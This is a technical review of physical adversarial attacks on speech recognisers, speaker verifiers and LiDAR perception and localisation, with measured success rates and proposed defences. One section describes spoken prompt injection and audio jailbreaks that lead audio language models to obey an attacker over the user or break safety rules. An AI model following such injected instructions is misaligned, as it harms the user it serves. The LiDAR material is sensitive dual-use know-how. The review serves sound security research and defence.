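Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, objected that Yakura and Sakuma's attack required access to the room. Their own attack on Kaldi used only simulated rooms. Each was box-shaped, 2 to 15 metres long and wide, with random positions for the loudspeaker and microphone and a reverberation time of up to one second. They added the convolution with the room's impulse response to the recogniser's network as an extra first layer, so that the gradient passed through it, and simulated a new room after every ten steps.

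Schönherr and colleagues measured success by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words in a reference text. The reference is normally what was spoken, but they used the attacker's text, so a lower rate is better for the attacker and an attack fully succeeds only at 0%.

The experiment used 20 altered recordings for each condition, each played five times with the loudspeaker about 3 metres from the microphone. At a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, the word error rate was 42%, and five of the 20 recordings produced a perfect transcript. At 0.65 seconds, the rate was 92%, with no perfect transcripts. These attacks simulated only the first 512 samples of each room response, about 32 milliseconds at the usual sampling rate. Simulating 8,192 samples, about half a second, lowered the rate at 0.65 seconds to 69%, with two perfect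 transcripts, but made the alteration louder.

Schönherr and colleagues also compared this general attack with one tailored to the room, and concluded that the general version was more likely to succeed. When the original recording was speech, the general version did have a lower word error rate, 42% against 65%. But across speech, music and birdsong, each version produced six perfect transcripts out of 60. The general attack was more often nearly right, which may not be enough to trigger a command. The comparison therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that knowing the room gave no clear advantage.

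They then tested the general attack in three other rooms, with and without furniture or a wall blocking the direct path:

| Room | Reverberation time | Word error rate, clear path | Word error rate, blocked path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room | 0.80 s | 40% (2 of 20 perfect) | 71% (none) |
| Meeting room | 0.74 s | 55% (1 of 20) | 62% (none) |
| Office | 0.64 s | 74% (1 of 20) | 83% (1 of 20) |

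The room with the longest reverberation gave the best result, so reverberation time alone is a poor predictor of the result. In the blocked test in the office, one recording still worked with the loudspeaker outside an open door. Camera attacks have no equivalent, since a camera cannot record a sticker in the next room. The survey of embodied AI by Li and colleagues also lists BarrierBypass, a 2023 attack that sends voice commands through physical barriers.

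An attacker can prepare many recordings and use only the best, so even one success in 20 is a concern. These rates are still far below the 100% that Yakura and Sakuma achieved, but they used short phrases at half a metre and chose which versions to use by playing them.

### Hiding the change under louder sounds

A loud sound makes quieter ones at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called psychoacoustic masking. MP3 compression relies on it to discard sounds that people would not hear. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used it to hide an attack on Lingvo, a sequence-to-sequence recogniser. For each short stretch of the original recording, they calculated a masking threshold $\theta_x(k)$, the level below which a listener would not notice an added sound in frequency band $k$. They then minimised

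$$L_{net}(x+\delta,\,l)+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

$L_{net}$ is the recogniser's loss for the target sentence, $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the change in band $k$, and $K$ is the number of bands. The second term is zero wherever the change stays below the threshold, so the attack can use loud moments without penalty. The program raised $\alpha$ when the attack was succeeding and lowered it when it was failing. A large change was hard to push below the threshold, so the program began with a small one that already fooled the recogniser.

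When supplied as files, all 1,000 examples produced the intended full sentence. In simulated rooms, none did. Qin and colleagues then optimised over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested on 100 others, with and without the masking term. They also asked listeners whether they heard any noise:

| Version | Success in simulated rooms | Judged noisy by listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 0% | 66% |
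| With masking | 0% | 23% |
| Optimised for rooms | 63% | 100% |
| Optimised for rooms, with masking | 50% | 83% |

Listeners also reported noise in 19% of the unaltered recordings presented with the first two versions and in 6% of those presented with the last two. The same simulated rooms disrupted ordinary speech much less than they disrupted the file-based attacks, although Lingvo's word error rate on ordinary speech still rose from 4% to 15%.

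Echoes alone do not make a hidden change audible. In each frequency band, a room strengthens or weakens the recording and the change by roughly the same factor, as long as most of the echo energy arrives within the time window used for the calculation, here about an eighth of a second. But masking keeps the change weak except where the recording is loud, while surviving in many rooms requires the change to be strong enough to work even when echoes from other moments overlap it. Yakura and Sakuma's results are consistent with this conflict, because accepting failure in up to half of the plays allowed a quieter change for every clip and phrase.

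Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples did not fully work over the air. Schönherr and colleagues tested masking with real playback. With the shorter room responses, masking raised the word error rate from 42% to 70%, and no transcript was perfect. With the longer ones, two of the 20 recordings still worked. They note that an earlier masked attack by Szurley and Kolter worked over the air only in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes.

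### Attacks on newer recognisers

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) tried the same combination on Wav2Vec2. He optimised against more than 700 simulated rooms at once, filtered the sound to imitate a loudspeaker and microphone, and added random silence at both ends because an attacker cannot know how the recogniser will divide the recording into windows. He then played each attack ten times through a portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop.

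The best version produced the exact target text in four out of ten plays, with an average word error rate of 9% against that text. Without room simulation, it never succeeded, and the word error rate was 87%. Leaving out the random silence reduced the successes to one in ten, and leaving out the imitation of the loudspeaker and microphone reduced them to two in ten.

Surprisingly, Protopopov's attack worked better with masking than without it; the otherwise identical unmasked version never produced the exact text. The longer optimisation may explain this better than the masking does, because the program stopped as soon as it met its goal, which took 11.5 hours with masking and one hour without. The result also comes from ten plays of a single recording. People still heard the change as noise, and Protopopov had hoped to make the masking much stronger but gave up after two days of computing.

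A different approach avoids adding noise altogether. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, alter a description of the speech and then rebuild the sound from it. A speech model $E$ converts the recording into features that capture how it sounds, the attacker changes these, and a vocoder $V$, a network that generates sound from such features, produces the new recording:

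$$x_{adv}=V\big(E(x)+\delta\big),\qquad \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert E(x)\rVert}\le 0.1$$

The optimisation lowers the probability that the recogniser Whisper-small assigns to the correct transcript. It also penalises abrupt changes in the speech features and excess high-frequency sound, both of which make generated speech sound artificial.

Liao and colleagues played 100 English utterances by three speakers through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them with smartphones. Measured against the words actually spoken, the word error rate was 7.45% for the clean recordings and 78.23% for the altered ones. The low rate for clean speech shows that playback and re-recording caused few errors by themselves. The vocoder used to rebuild the speech is also unlikely to explain the errors in the altered recordings, because the rate was only 6.6% in a digital test without the attack term. But all the recordings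 came from one indoor set-up at a fixed volume, and Liao and colleagues describe the result as an initial validation.

People had much less trouble with the altered speech. Ten volunteers judged the clean and altered clips indistinguishable in 86% of pairs, and their transcripts of the altered speech had a word error rate of 5.5%. The attack seems to avoid the trade-off between audibility and robustness, but it has an easier task because it is untargeted, so it can spoil a transcript but cannot make a device carry out a chosen command.

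The attack also transferred between recognisers when the recordings were supplied as files. Recordings optimised on Whisper-small caused word error rates of 53% on Whisper-large and about 40% on two recognisers of a different design. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues found that gradient-optimised attacks hardly transferred between speech systems. That no longer holds for attacks that only need to cause errors, but it may still hold for attacks that must produce a particular sentence.

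*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) proposes protecting private conversations by adding a sound that keeps commercial speech recognisers from transcribing them. The method averages over 615 measured room responses to make the protection robust, the same technique used for attacks.

### Recognising words and recognising voices

Speech recognition and speaker verification use the same kind of recording for different purposes. A recogniser outputs the words, whoever said them. A speaker verifier checks whether the voice belongs to a particular person, often whatever the words are. It typically converts the whole recording into one list of numbers, $e(x)$, and compares this with the list $e_s$ stored when the person enrolled:

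$$\text{accept if}\quad \frac{\langle e(x),\,e_s\rangle}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e_s\rVert}\ge\text{threshold}$$

A targeted attack on a speech recogniser has to make it output the right letters in the right order, whereas an attack on a speaker verifier only has to push one score above the threshold and can use the whole recording to do so. An attack on a device that transcribes commands but accepts them only in its owner's voice would have to do both at once.

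Echoes are a serious obstacle to attacks on speaker verification too. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes one that used an estimated room impulse response and succeeded 98% of the time in digital simulations but 50% of the time over the air. If failures were independent, such an attacker would need two attempts on average, so limiting the number of attempts would be a useful precaution.

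Test conditions matter as much for detectors as they do for recognisers. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) presents a collection of replayed attacks based on 10,300 utterances by 103 speakers, recorded in a soundproof studio with the loudspeaker 0.3 metres from the microphone. This set-up is meant to isolate the effects of the equipment and the attack method. It leaves out most of the echo and noise of an ordinary room, so results on these recordings may not carry over to one.

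### Spoken instructions to audio language models

Audio language models can follow spoken requests, much as vision-language models follow printed text. Attackers can still use computed changes to the audio against them. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) averages over room responses so that its altered audio survives echoes and can make such a model break its safety rules. A plain spoken instruction needs no such protection, because developers build these models to understand people talking in ordinary rooms. The attacker still has to compete with the user's voice and avoid suspicion.

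Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied malicious instructions that overlap with the user's own speech. They disguised the instructions in ten ways. Some made the words hard to hear, and others made them hard to understand, for example by using a language the user doesn't know. A few used ultrasound, which exploits the microphone itself. In digital tests on 11 models with simulated tools, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 69% of trials on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 27%, but it carried out only 42% of the user's instructions when there was no attack, so some of its apparent resistance is probably just weaker ability.

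The type of disguise made an even larger difference. Across all the models, foreign-language instructions succeeded in 72% of trials and whispered ones in 6%.

The physical tests are much more limited. Liu and colleagues report whether a foreign-language instruction worked on each of three unnamed models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres. It did in ten of the 12 cases. The attack failed on one model at 3 metres but worked on it at 4 and 5, which suggests that chance played a part. Because these are individual cases, they show that the attack can work at such distances but not how often it would. In a separate test at half a metre, the average success rate over all the disguises fell from 69% with the source straight ahead to 28% with it at a right angle.

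The user may notice the attack. When the attacker's instruction covered more than three quarters of the user's speech, the models often completed the user's own request less than 20% of the time. In a test with 20 volunteers, people often noticed a voice in a foreign language or dialect but did not understand the instruction.

Outdoors, there is more background noise and there are fewer walls to reflect sound. Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, tested playback on a noisy street and inside a car, though for models that identify everyday sounds instead of words. They generated new recordings, such as a cat's meow that a model would classify as a gunshot. When these sounds were re-recorded with a phone, the model Audio Flamingo 2 still gave 18–19% of them the chosen wrong label. It labelled only 40–49% of the clean digital recordings correctly.

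Sounds from different sources add together at the microphone, so a defender can try to separate them. Liu and colleagues built a filter that splits a recording into voices and blocks a command that seems to come from a second speaker. It lowered the success rate of foreign-language instructions from 72% to 29%. But microphones normally pick up other people's voices too, and with the sound of a meeting in the background, the filter wrongly blocked 35% of harmless commands.

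## How does an attacker add false points to a LiDAR scan or remove real ones?

A LiDAR normally records one distance for each laser pulse it sends, so an attacker's pulse can replace the real echo if it is stronger and arrives while the receiver is active. The sensor then records a false point in the direction it was measuring, at a distance set by the false pulse's arrival time. An attacker who controls that time to within a nanosecond controls the distance to within 15 centimetres. Researchers call an attack injection if it adds points to create an object, and removal if it makes a real object's points disappear.

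### Attacks that need the sensor's timing and attacks that do not

The simplest way to add false points is a relay attack, which captures the LiDAR's pulses and sends them back. Petit and others produced at least 200 false points this way in 2015. Relayed light cannot arrive earlier than a real echo from the attacker's position, so the false points always appear in the attacker's direction but farther away. This makes the attack less useful for forcing a car to brake, because the attacker's equipment would be a nearer obstacle.

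To place a point closer, the attacker must prepare a false echo for a pulse that the LiDAR has not yet sent. This is possible if the LiDAR fires on a fixed schedule. The attacker detects one pulse, works out when and in which direction the LiDAR will send the next ones, and times the false echoes to match.

An attacker can use the same timing to remove points. Most LiDARs discard echoes from within a short minimum distance because they cannot measure such short delays accurately. In *You Can't See Me* (2023), Yulong Cao, Bhupathiraju and others made an object's points appear closer than this minimum, so the sensor discarded them. They removed about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian.

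High-frequency removal doesn't require the attacker to synchronize with the LiDAR's pulses. If the attacker fires $f$ pulses a second, one always arrives within $1/f$ seconds after each LiDAR pulse, so every real point under attack moves to a random distance between 0 and $c/2f$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Some of these distances are too short or too long for the sensor to report, and the rest look like noise. An older method, which dazzled the sensor with a continuous beam, hid only a metal plate about 40 centimetres wide, for less than four seconds.

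| Aim | Synchronised with the LiDAR's pulses | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Points in a chosen shape, nearer or farther than the attacker | Relayed points behind the attacker, or points at random distances |
| Removal | Real points moved inside the minimum distance, where the LiDAR discards them | Real points scattered to random distances |

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, call synchronised attacks white-box and asynchronous ones black-box, so their labels describe the attacker's knowledge of the sensor's timing, not of the detector. The 2019 attack by Cao and colleagues is white-box in both senses, while high-frequency removal is black-box in both.

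### From 10 points to more than 6,000

In 2017, Shin and others produced the first synchronised false points, about 10 of them in a single horizontal line. In 2019, Cao and colleagues could inject around 100 points, about 60 of them reliably, within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. In 2020, Sun and colleagues reached 200 points within 10 degrees. A real car a few metres ahead produces about 2,000 points and spans about 15 degrees, so none of these attackers could reproduce a whole car, and they had to find a detector that would accept a much less complete set of points.

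Cao and colleagues first tried adding their points to recorded scans without considering the detector. They replayed points from the 2017 attack and from their own, placed them at 100 angles around the car and tried 100 random shapes. Baidu Apollo's detector reported no obstacle in any of these tests.

They then treated the false points as an optimisation problem. Apollo's detector looks at the road from above, divides it into 512 by 512 cells and calculates two values for each cell: the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, $Q_{obj}$, and a confidence in the detection, $Q_{pos}$. The attacker rotates the group of false points by an angle $\theta$, shifts it by a distance $\rho$ and stretches its height by a factor $s$, looking for

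$$\min_{\theta,\,\rho,\,s}\;\sum_{\text{cells}}\big(1-Q_{pos}\,Q_{obj}\big)\,G$$

where $G$ is a weight that is largest at the spot where the false obstacle should appear. Following the gradient from one starting position usually led to a poor solution. Starting from many positions raised the average success rate from 19% to 43% over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points, and to about 75% with 60 points.

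So few points were enough partly because the view from above loses information about height. In one case, the detector grouped 20 false points with ordinary reflections from the road surface and so reported an obstacle made of 283 points.

In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made the driving software plan to slow the car from 43 km/h to a stop within a second. Another kept a waiting car from moving after the traffic light turned green. The simulator moves the car exactly as planned and doesn't model physical braking, so these results apply only to the software's decisions. Cao and colleagues had measured the spoofing indoors and then added the false points to road recordings.

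### Why detectors accepted an incomplete car

Sun and colleagues looked for a more general explanation. A real car can produce few points when another object hides most of it or when it is far away, and a detector has to recognise it in both cases. A car 6 metres ahead with nothing in front of it cannot produce so few points, but they suspected that detectors did not check whether a car with few points was actually hidden or distant.

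Researchers took 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, and moved each car's points to an unobstructed spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. All three detectors still reported every car. For 99.5% of the hidden cars, the detector's confidence changed by less than 10%. One of the moved cars consisted of 38 points and was less than 5 degrees wide.

An attacker can therefore copy the points of a hidden or distant car without knowing anything about the detector. With more than 60 points, this worked over 80% of the time on all three detectors, levelling off at around 85%. The tests were again mostly digital. Sun and colleagues created only two patterns, of 47 and 140 points, with a real laser, and these succeeded 75% to 98% of the time when added to the recordings.

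The detectors' mistake also suggests a defence. A laser beam cannot pass through a solid car, so the space inside a real car should contain few places that beams have crossed. The first of two defences, CARLO, checks every reported box with two ratios:

$$f=\frac{\text{cells in the box that beams passed through}}{\text{all cells in the box}},\qquad g=\frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{all points in the beams that meet the box}}$$

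Both $f$ and $g$ are small for a real car and large for a sparse imitation. The ratio $f$ separates the two more reliably but takes about 100 milliseconds to calculate for one vehicle, whereas $g$ takes about 5. CARLO therefore uses $g$ for the clear cases and calculates $f$ only for the rest, which brings the average to 8.5 milliseconds. CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.5% but also rejected a few real vehicles, all at least 40 metres away.

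The second defence, sequential view fusion, changes the detector. It first processes the scan from the LiDAR's viewpoint, where a hidden car and the object hiding it appear side by side, and estimates how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. The detector then uses these estimates along with the points' three-dimensional positions. This reduced the attacks' average success rate to 2.3%, but the detector has to be retrained, and it was slightly less accurate on ordinary scans. Attacks designed with knowledge of either defence also failed.

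Both defences depend on the attacker being unable to inject enough points. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with about 1,500 well-placed points could imitate a car well enough that no check on the scan would detect it, and that the safest response would then be an emergency stop. Within a few years, attackers could inject several times that many points.

### Drawing a complete car

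Sato and colleagues improved the optics and electronics of earlier equipment, which let them inject between 6,100 and 8,000 points across more than 80 degrees into a VLP-16, the LiDAR that earlier researchers had nearly always used. They could still inject more than 6,500 points at 10 metres outdoors in daylight, although the 2023 removal study had found that daylight and distance sharply reduced the number of injected points. Sato and colleagues attribute the difference to better focusing.

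They were also the first to measure how accurately an attacker can draw a chosen shape. A point $x$ that the attacker wants to place ends up at

$$x'=x+\big(\delta_{rand}+\delta_{inner}+\delta_{inter}\big)\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

The fraction is the direction of the beam. The error $\delta_{inner}$ varies from point to point within a scan and was about 10 centimetres. The error $\delta_{inter}$ shifts the whole shape between scans and was about 35 centimetres, equivalent to a timing error of just over 2 nanoseconds. For a LiDAR with a fixed schedule, $\delta_{rand}$ is zero.

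With this accuracy and number of points, an attacker can imitate the visible surface of a nearby car and no longer has to rely on the detector accepting a car with missing parts. The assumption behind CARLO and similar checks therefore no longer holds, at least on the VLP-16.

### What happened on other LiDARs

The nine LiDARs in the study were three older ones, released in 2016 and 2017, and six newer ones, released from 2019 to 2021. Designers of the newer models had added features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from disturbing one another. Five of the six vary the interval between pulses (timing randomisation), and the sixth, the XT32, marks its pulses (pulse fingerprinting). The main measurements cover seven of the nine:

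| LiDAR | Relevant feature | False points injected | Real points removed by high-frequency removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Fixed schedule | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Fixed schedule, two pulses at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | 28 |
| Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | about 206,000 |
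| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

Sato and colleagues could inject a shape of their choice only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c fires two pulses at once, and the attacker's beam is too wide to spoof them separately, so the two false points in each pair appear at the same distance. The attacker can therefore inject a flat wall but not a detailed shape. On the five newer models in the table, the attacker cannot predict when the next pulse will fire or how it will be marked, so the injected points appear at random distances.

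The newer LiDARs cannot be ranked by security from these numbers. The OS1-32 recorded only 28 false points, partly because the researchers had no laser to match its unusual wavelength of 865 nanometres. That cannot be the full explanation, since the L515 uses 860 nanometres and lost most of its points. The two sensors may filter light differently. The L515's figures differ enormously between the two attacks, probably because it measures only up to 9 metres. Most random distances are longer than that, so a real point disappears without a false one replacing it.

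Synchronised removal failed on all the newer LiDARs, but high-frequency removal still worked under timing randomisation. On the older VLP-16, high-frequency removal erased 78% of the points in the affected area, compared with 97% for synchronised removal.

The XT32 lost only 113 points because it sends its pulses in pairs and appears to check the interval between them. The sensor accepts a false echo only if its pulses are the right interval apart, which random pulses occasionally are. Sato and colleagues inferred this from recordings of the pulses, as the manufacturer has not published the details.

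### How much the two features protect a detector

Sato and colleagues simulated attacks on five object detectors to find out how these differences affect detection, with a false or real car at distances from 0 to 14 metres. They modelled timing randomisation with the error $\delta_{rand}$, using the variation they had measured on each LiDAR. They modelled fingerprinting by keeping only a random selection of the attacker's points.

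Timing randomisation usually made injection much harder, but its effect depended heavily on the recordings used to train the detector. The table gives results for one design, PointPillars, trained on five different collections:

| Training data | Injection success, no randomisation | Average over five levels of randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
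| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo's own data | 88% | 10% |

Detectors trained on Lyft or nuScenes recordings reported a car even from 10 points chosen at random from a car, so scattering the points made little difference. The same sensitivity made real cars harder to hide from them. Detectors trained on Waymo or Apollo data were better at resisting false cars but lost real ones more easily. Adjusting a detector to ignore false objects may therefore make real ones easier to remove.

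Sato and colleagues recommend making the randomisation as strong as possible. Their results support this for the Apollo detector, where the attack's success rate fell from 48% with the weakest randomisation to 1% with the strongest. But for the KITTI version, the success rate rose from 2% to 60%. They counted any detection that overlapped the target area at all as a success, so widely scattered points may have triggered an unrelated detection there.

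The simulated errors also look twice as large as they should be. The Helios varies its timing with a standard deviation of 5 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 0.75 metres, but the simulation used 1.5 metres. The figures for the other LiDARs differ by the same factor. The estimates of how much protection existing sensors provide may therefore be wrong.

Fingerprinting did little against injection. Keeping only 100 of the attacker's points, roughly as many as got past the XT32's check, lowered the success rate by 3% on average, because detectors are good at recognising cars from few points. For the same reason, fingerprinting worked much better against removal, where most of the real car's points survived. Removal's success rate was 63% lower on average for the XT32 than for the VLP-16. For the Helios, it was 35% lower, though the two sensors also differ in other ways, such as their vertical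 field of view.

In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo approached a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. When high-frequency removal began at 18 metres or more, the car hit the vehicle in all ten trials with each of three sensors, the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. When it began at 10 metres, there was one collision in 30 trials with these sensors, presumably because the car was already braking. With the XT32, there were no collisions at any distance. The attack still hid the vehicle from Apollo's detector 32% of the time with that sensor, but a tracker can keep an object that the detector loses only occasionally.

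The researchers also tested removal on real parked cars. Apollo's detector failed to detect five of them for more than 10 seconds straight, but neither the LiDAR nor the cars were moving.

### Road tests at 60 km/h

When the target is moving, the attacker must also keep aiming at its LiDAR. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree puts the attacker off by about 1.7 metres, enough to miss a sensor on a car's roof. Earlier attacks on moving LiDARs had worked only at speeds up to 5 km/h or when the attacker moved alongside.

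*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a car driving at up to 60 km/h. The researchers' equipment found the LiDAR by the infrared light it sends out. An active sensor can be located this way, unlike a camera. Software that looked for the sensor's shape in ordinary pictures could not find it even at 10 metres.

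A pedestrian stood 2 metres beside the lane while the car approached on a private road. The attacker, at the roadside about 10 metres from the pedestrian, began aiming when the car was 110 metres away. The main test used the Horizon, which has timing randomisation, and high-frequency removal. A second test used the AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting, and an improved version of the attack. The table compares how often each detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h with how often it did so when there was no attack:

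| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

On the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs roughly that distance just to brake, so to have time to react it would have to detect the pedestrian from farther away, at distances where the attack almost always worked. Higher speed did not reduce the success rate.

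The AT128 results need more caution. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50% success rate at that range is not evidence that the attack worked. The attack clearly worked beyond 30 metres. Below 10 metres, the detector did better under attack than without it, which the attack is unlikely to explain.

The improved attack gets past fingerprinting by sending pulses so densely that some pair is likely to have an acceptable interval. If the LiDAR tolerates an error of $T_\alpha$ in the interval and the attacker's pulses are $T_A$ apart, the chance of passing the check is ideally

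$$\min\left(1,\frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right)$$

A laser that fires at this rate overheats and becomes too weak to replace the real echo. The attacker therefore fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, and lets the laser cool in between. The attacker must know roughly where the LiDAR is in its scan, but not when it fires each pulse, so Sato and colleagues call the attack grey-box, a label that again refers to knowledge of timing.

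With both sensor and target stationary, the improved attack removed all the points in a window 20 degrees wide on the AT128 and 96% of them on the XT32. Ordinary high-frequency removal eliminated about 20% at most. Outdoors, the improved attack hid a parked car from the XT32 in 98% of scans over 15 seconds. It worked less well in the moving test, mainly because the attacker's equipment sometimes failed to detect the AT128's light and so missed a scan. Sato and colleagues expect better equipment to solve this. A stricter fingerprint would help the defender, but it would need more pulses and therefore more laser power, which eye-safety limits restrict.

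Injection also worked at 60 km/h, on the older VLP-32c. The attacker created a false wall that stayed in one place on the road, with about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it and 250 at 50 to 60 metres. A wall suits this sensor because all its points can be at nearly the same distance. A false wall that appears in even a few scans may make the car brake hard, whereas an attacker who removes real points has to keep doing so until it is too late for the car to stop.

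A person was at the wheel in all these drives. To test complete driving software, Sato and colleagues used a small self-driving vehicle with a VLP-32c and Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable model of a car. Under high-frequency removal, it drove into the model. Its speed was limited to 5 km/h to avoid damage. In the injection test, it drove at up to 15 km/h, stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended. None of these tests showed a laser causing a self-driving car to crash at road speed, though the results at 60 km/h make it plausible.

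The road was also flat and straight, and the attacker knew the height of the LiDAR, so the equipment only had to turn from side to side. Sato and colleagues point out that robotaxi companies may have unpublished defences. High-frequency removal leaves a noise pattern that is rare in ordinary scans, so in one fairly simple defence, a car could detect the pattern and slow down even without knowing what the attack is hiding.

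### Misleading a vehicle about its own position

A self-driving vehicle also uses LiDAR to work out where it is. The software compares each scan with previous ones or with a stored map and finds the movement that best aligns them, a process called scan matching. An error in the estimated position affects everything the vehicle takes from its map, such as lanes and the positions of traffic lights. An error of 0.29 metres can be enough for the vehicle to touch the lane line on a local road, or 0.74 metres on a highway.

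Scan matching tolerates a good deal of missing data, because passing vehicles often block part of the view. Earlier random attacks had therefore had little effect on a vehicle's horizontal position. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, looked for places where the software depends on a few points that one attacker could reach. (SLAM stands for simultaneous localisation and mapping.)

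Let $J_i$ describe how the mismatch at point $i$ changes when the estimated position or orientation changes. Adding up the contributions of all points gives the matrix

$$H=\sum_i J_i^{T}J_i$$

The eigenvector of $H$ with the smallest eigenvalue, $v_{min}$, is the direction in which the scan constrains the position least. In a long tunnel with smooth walls, for example, this is the direction along the tunnel. If $u_i$ is the direction that point $i$ constrains most strongly, then

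$$I_i=\lvert v_{min}\cdot u_i\rvert$$

measures how much the software relies on that point where it is weakest. Nagata and colleagues combined these values into a score for each position on the route, which is high if the important points lie close together as seen from the vehicle. Open places scored high, and places surrounded by buildings scored low.

In simulations, the average position error stayed below 1 metre at places with low scores, except that a false wall caused an average error of almost 8 metres in one program, KISS-ICP, at places just below the high-score range. At the places with the highest scores, average errors ranged from 1.3 to 16.7 metres. Removing real points caused an average error of 14 metres when the attacker's position was chosen by this method, compared with about 1 metre when it was random.

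They then tested a ground vehicle with a VLP-32c outdoors, using three localisation programs:

| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency removal | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Injection | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

The headline figure of at least 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, therefore applies only to removal. Injection was stronger in simulation but weaker outdoors, because the attacker could alter only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 horizontal layers. All six figures are errors in the software's estimated position, not measurements of a vehicle leaving its lane.

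The conditions also favoured the attacker. Nagata and colleagues limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, and the vehicle located itself by LiDAR alone, without satellite positioning or inertial sensors. They suggested adding inertial sensors as a defence.

The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) also works among buildings and indoors, where the earlier one usually failed. The earlier false wall curved around the vehicle, so its effects pointed in many directions and partly cancelled. The new wall is flat or L-shaped, which pulls the position estimate consistently one way. It also moves towards or away from the vehicle, which creates a new mismatch in every scan. The wall cannot move too far between scans, because scan matching ignores points with no nearby counterpart in the previous scan.

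In a real test in surroundings with many features, the moving wall of false points distorted the output of FAST-LIO2, even though that program combines LiDAR with inertial measurements. The older attacks had no effect on it there.

The defence that Nagata and colleagues propose, ISD-SLAM, keeps the inertial estimate separate and uses it as a check. Inertial sensors and wheel rotation measure the vehicle's movement without observing its surroundings, so a laser cannot alter them through the scan. The software calculates

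$$D=w_{ori}E_{ori}+w_{speed}E_{speed}$$

where $E_{ori}$ is the disagreement between the two estimates about direction, $E_{speed}$ is their disagreement about speed, and the weights $w$ come from simulations. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores the LiDAR's estimate and continues on inertial data. After the attack, it restarts scan matching and joins the new path to the old one.

ISD-SLAM detected localisation errors caused by spoofing with more than 90% accuracy. Unlike an earlier defence, it doesn't need the LiDAR's raw signal, which commercial sensors normally don't expose. But small inertial errors add up over time, so it can maintain localisation better through a short attack than a long one. An attacker might try to shift the estimated position slowly enough to keep $D$ below the threshold.

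## Can a shaped or reflective object deceive LiDAR without a laser?

An object can deceive LiDAR without a laser, but only if it changes where the sensor's beams end. A printed pattern hardly does that, because it affects neither a beam's direction nor the time its echo takes to return. It can change the strength of the echo, which some detectors use, but Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, doubt that methods designed for pictures in natural light would work on a sensor that emits its own invisible light. That leaves the attacker with the object's shape, its position and the way its surface reflects. Because each beam has at most one point, changing these can only move a point along its beam or make it disappear, as *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* explains.

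### Computing a shape

The attacker usually describes the object as a mesh, a surface of flat triangles that meet at corners called vertices. Starting from a simple shape such as a cube or a sphere, a program first simulates the scan. With the sensor at the origin, a beam in direction $r_i$ produces a point where it first meets the surface $S$:

$$p_i=t_i\,r_i,\qquad t_i=\min\{t>0:\;t\,r_i\in S\}$$

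Cao and colleagues took the beam directions from a scan of a real road. They added the simulated object's points to that scan and deleted the road points that the object would have blocked.

The program then runs the detector on the combined scan and calculates how moving each vertex would change the result. Baidu Apollo's first processing step counts the points in each cell of a grid. This count stays the same when a point moves slightly, so the gradient is zero and the calculation fails. Cao and colleagues replaced the count with an approximation in which each point adds a fraction to the eight nearest cells. They called the whole method LiDAR-Adv.

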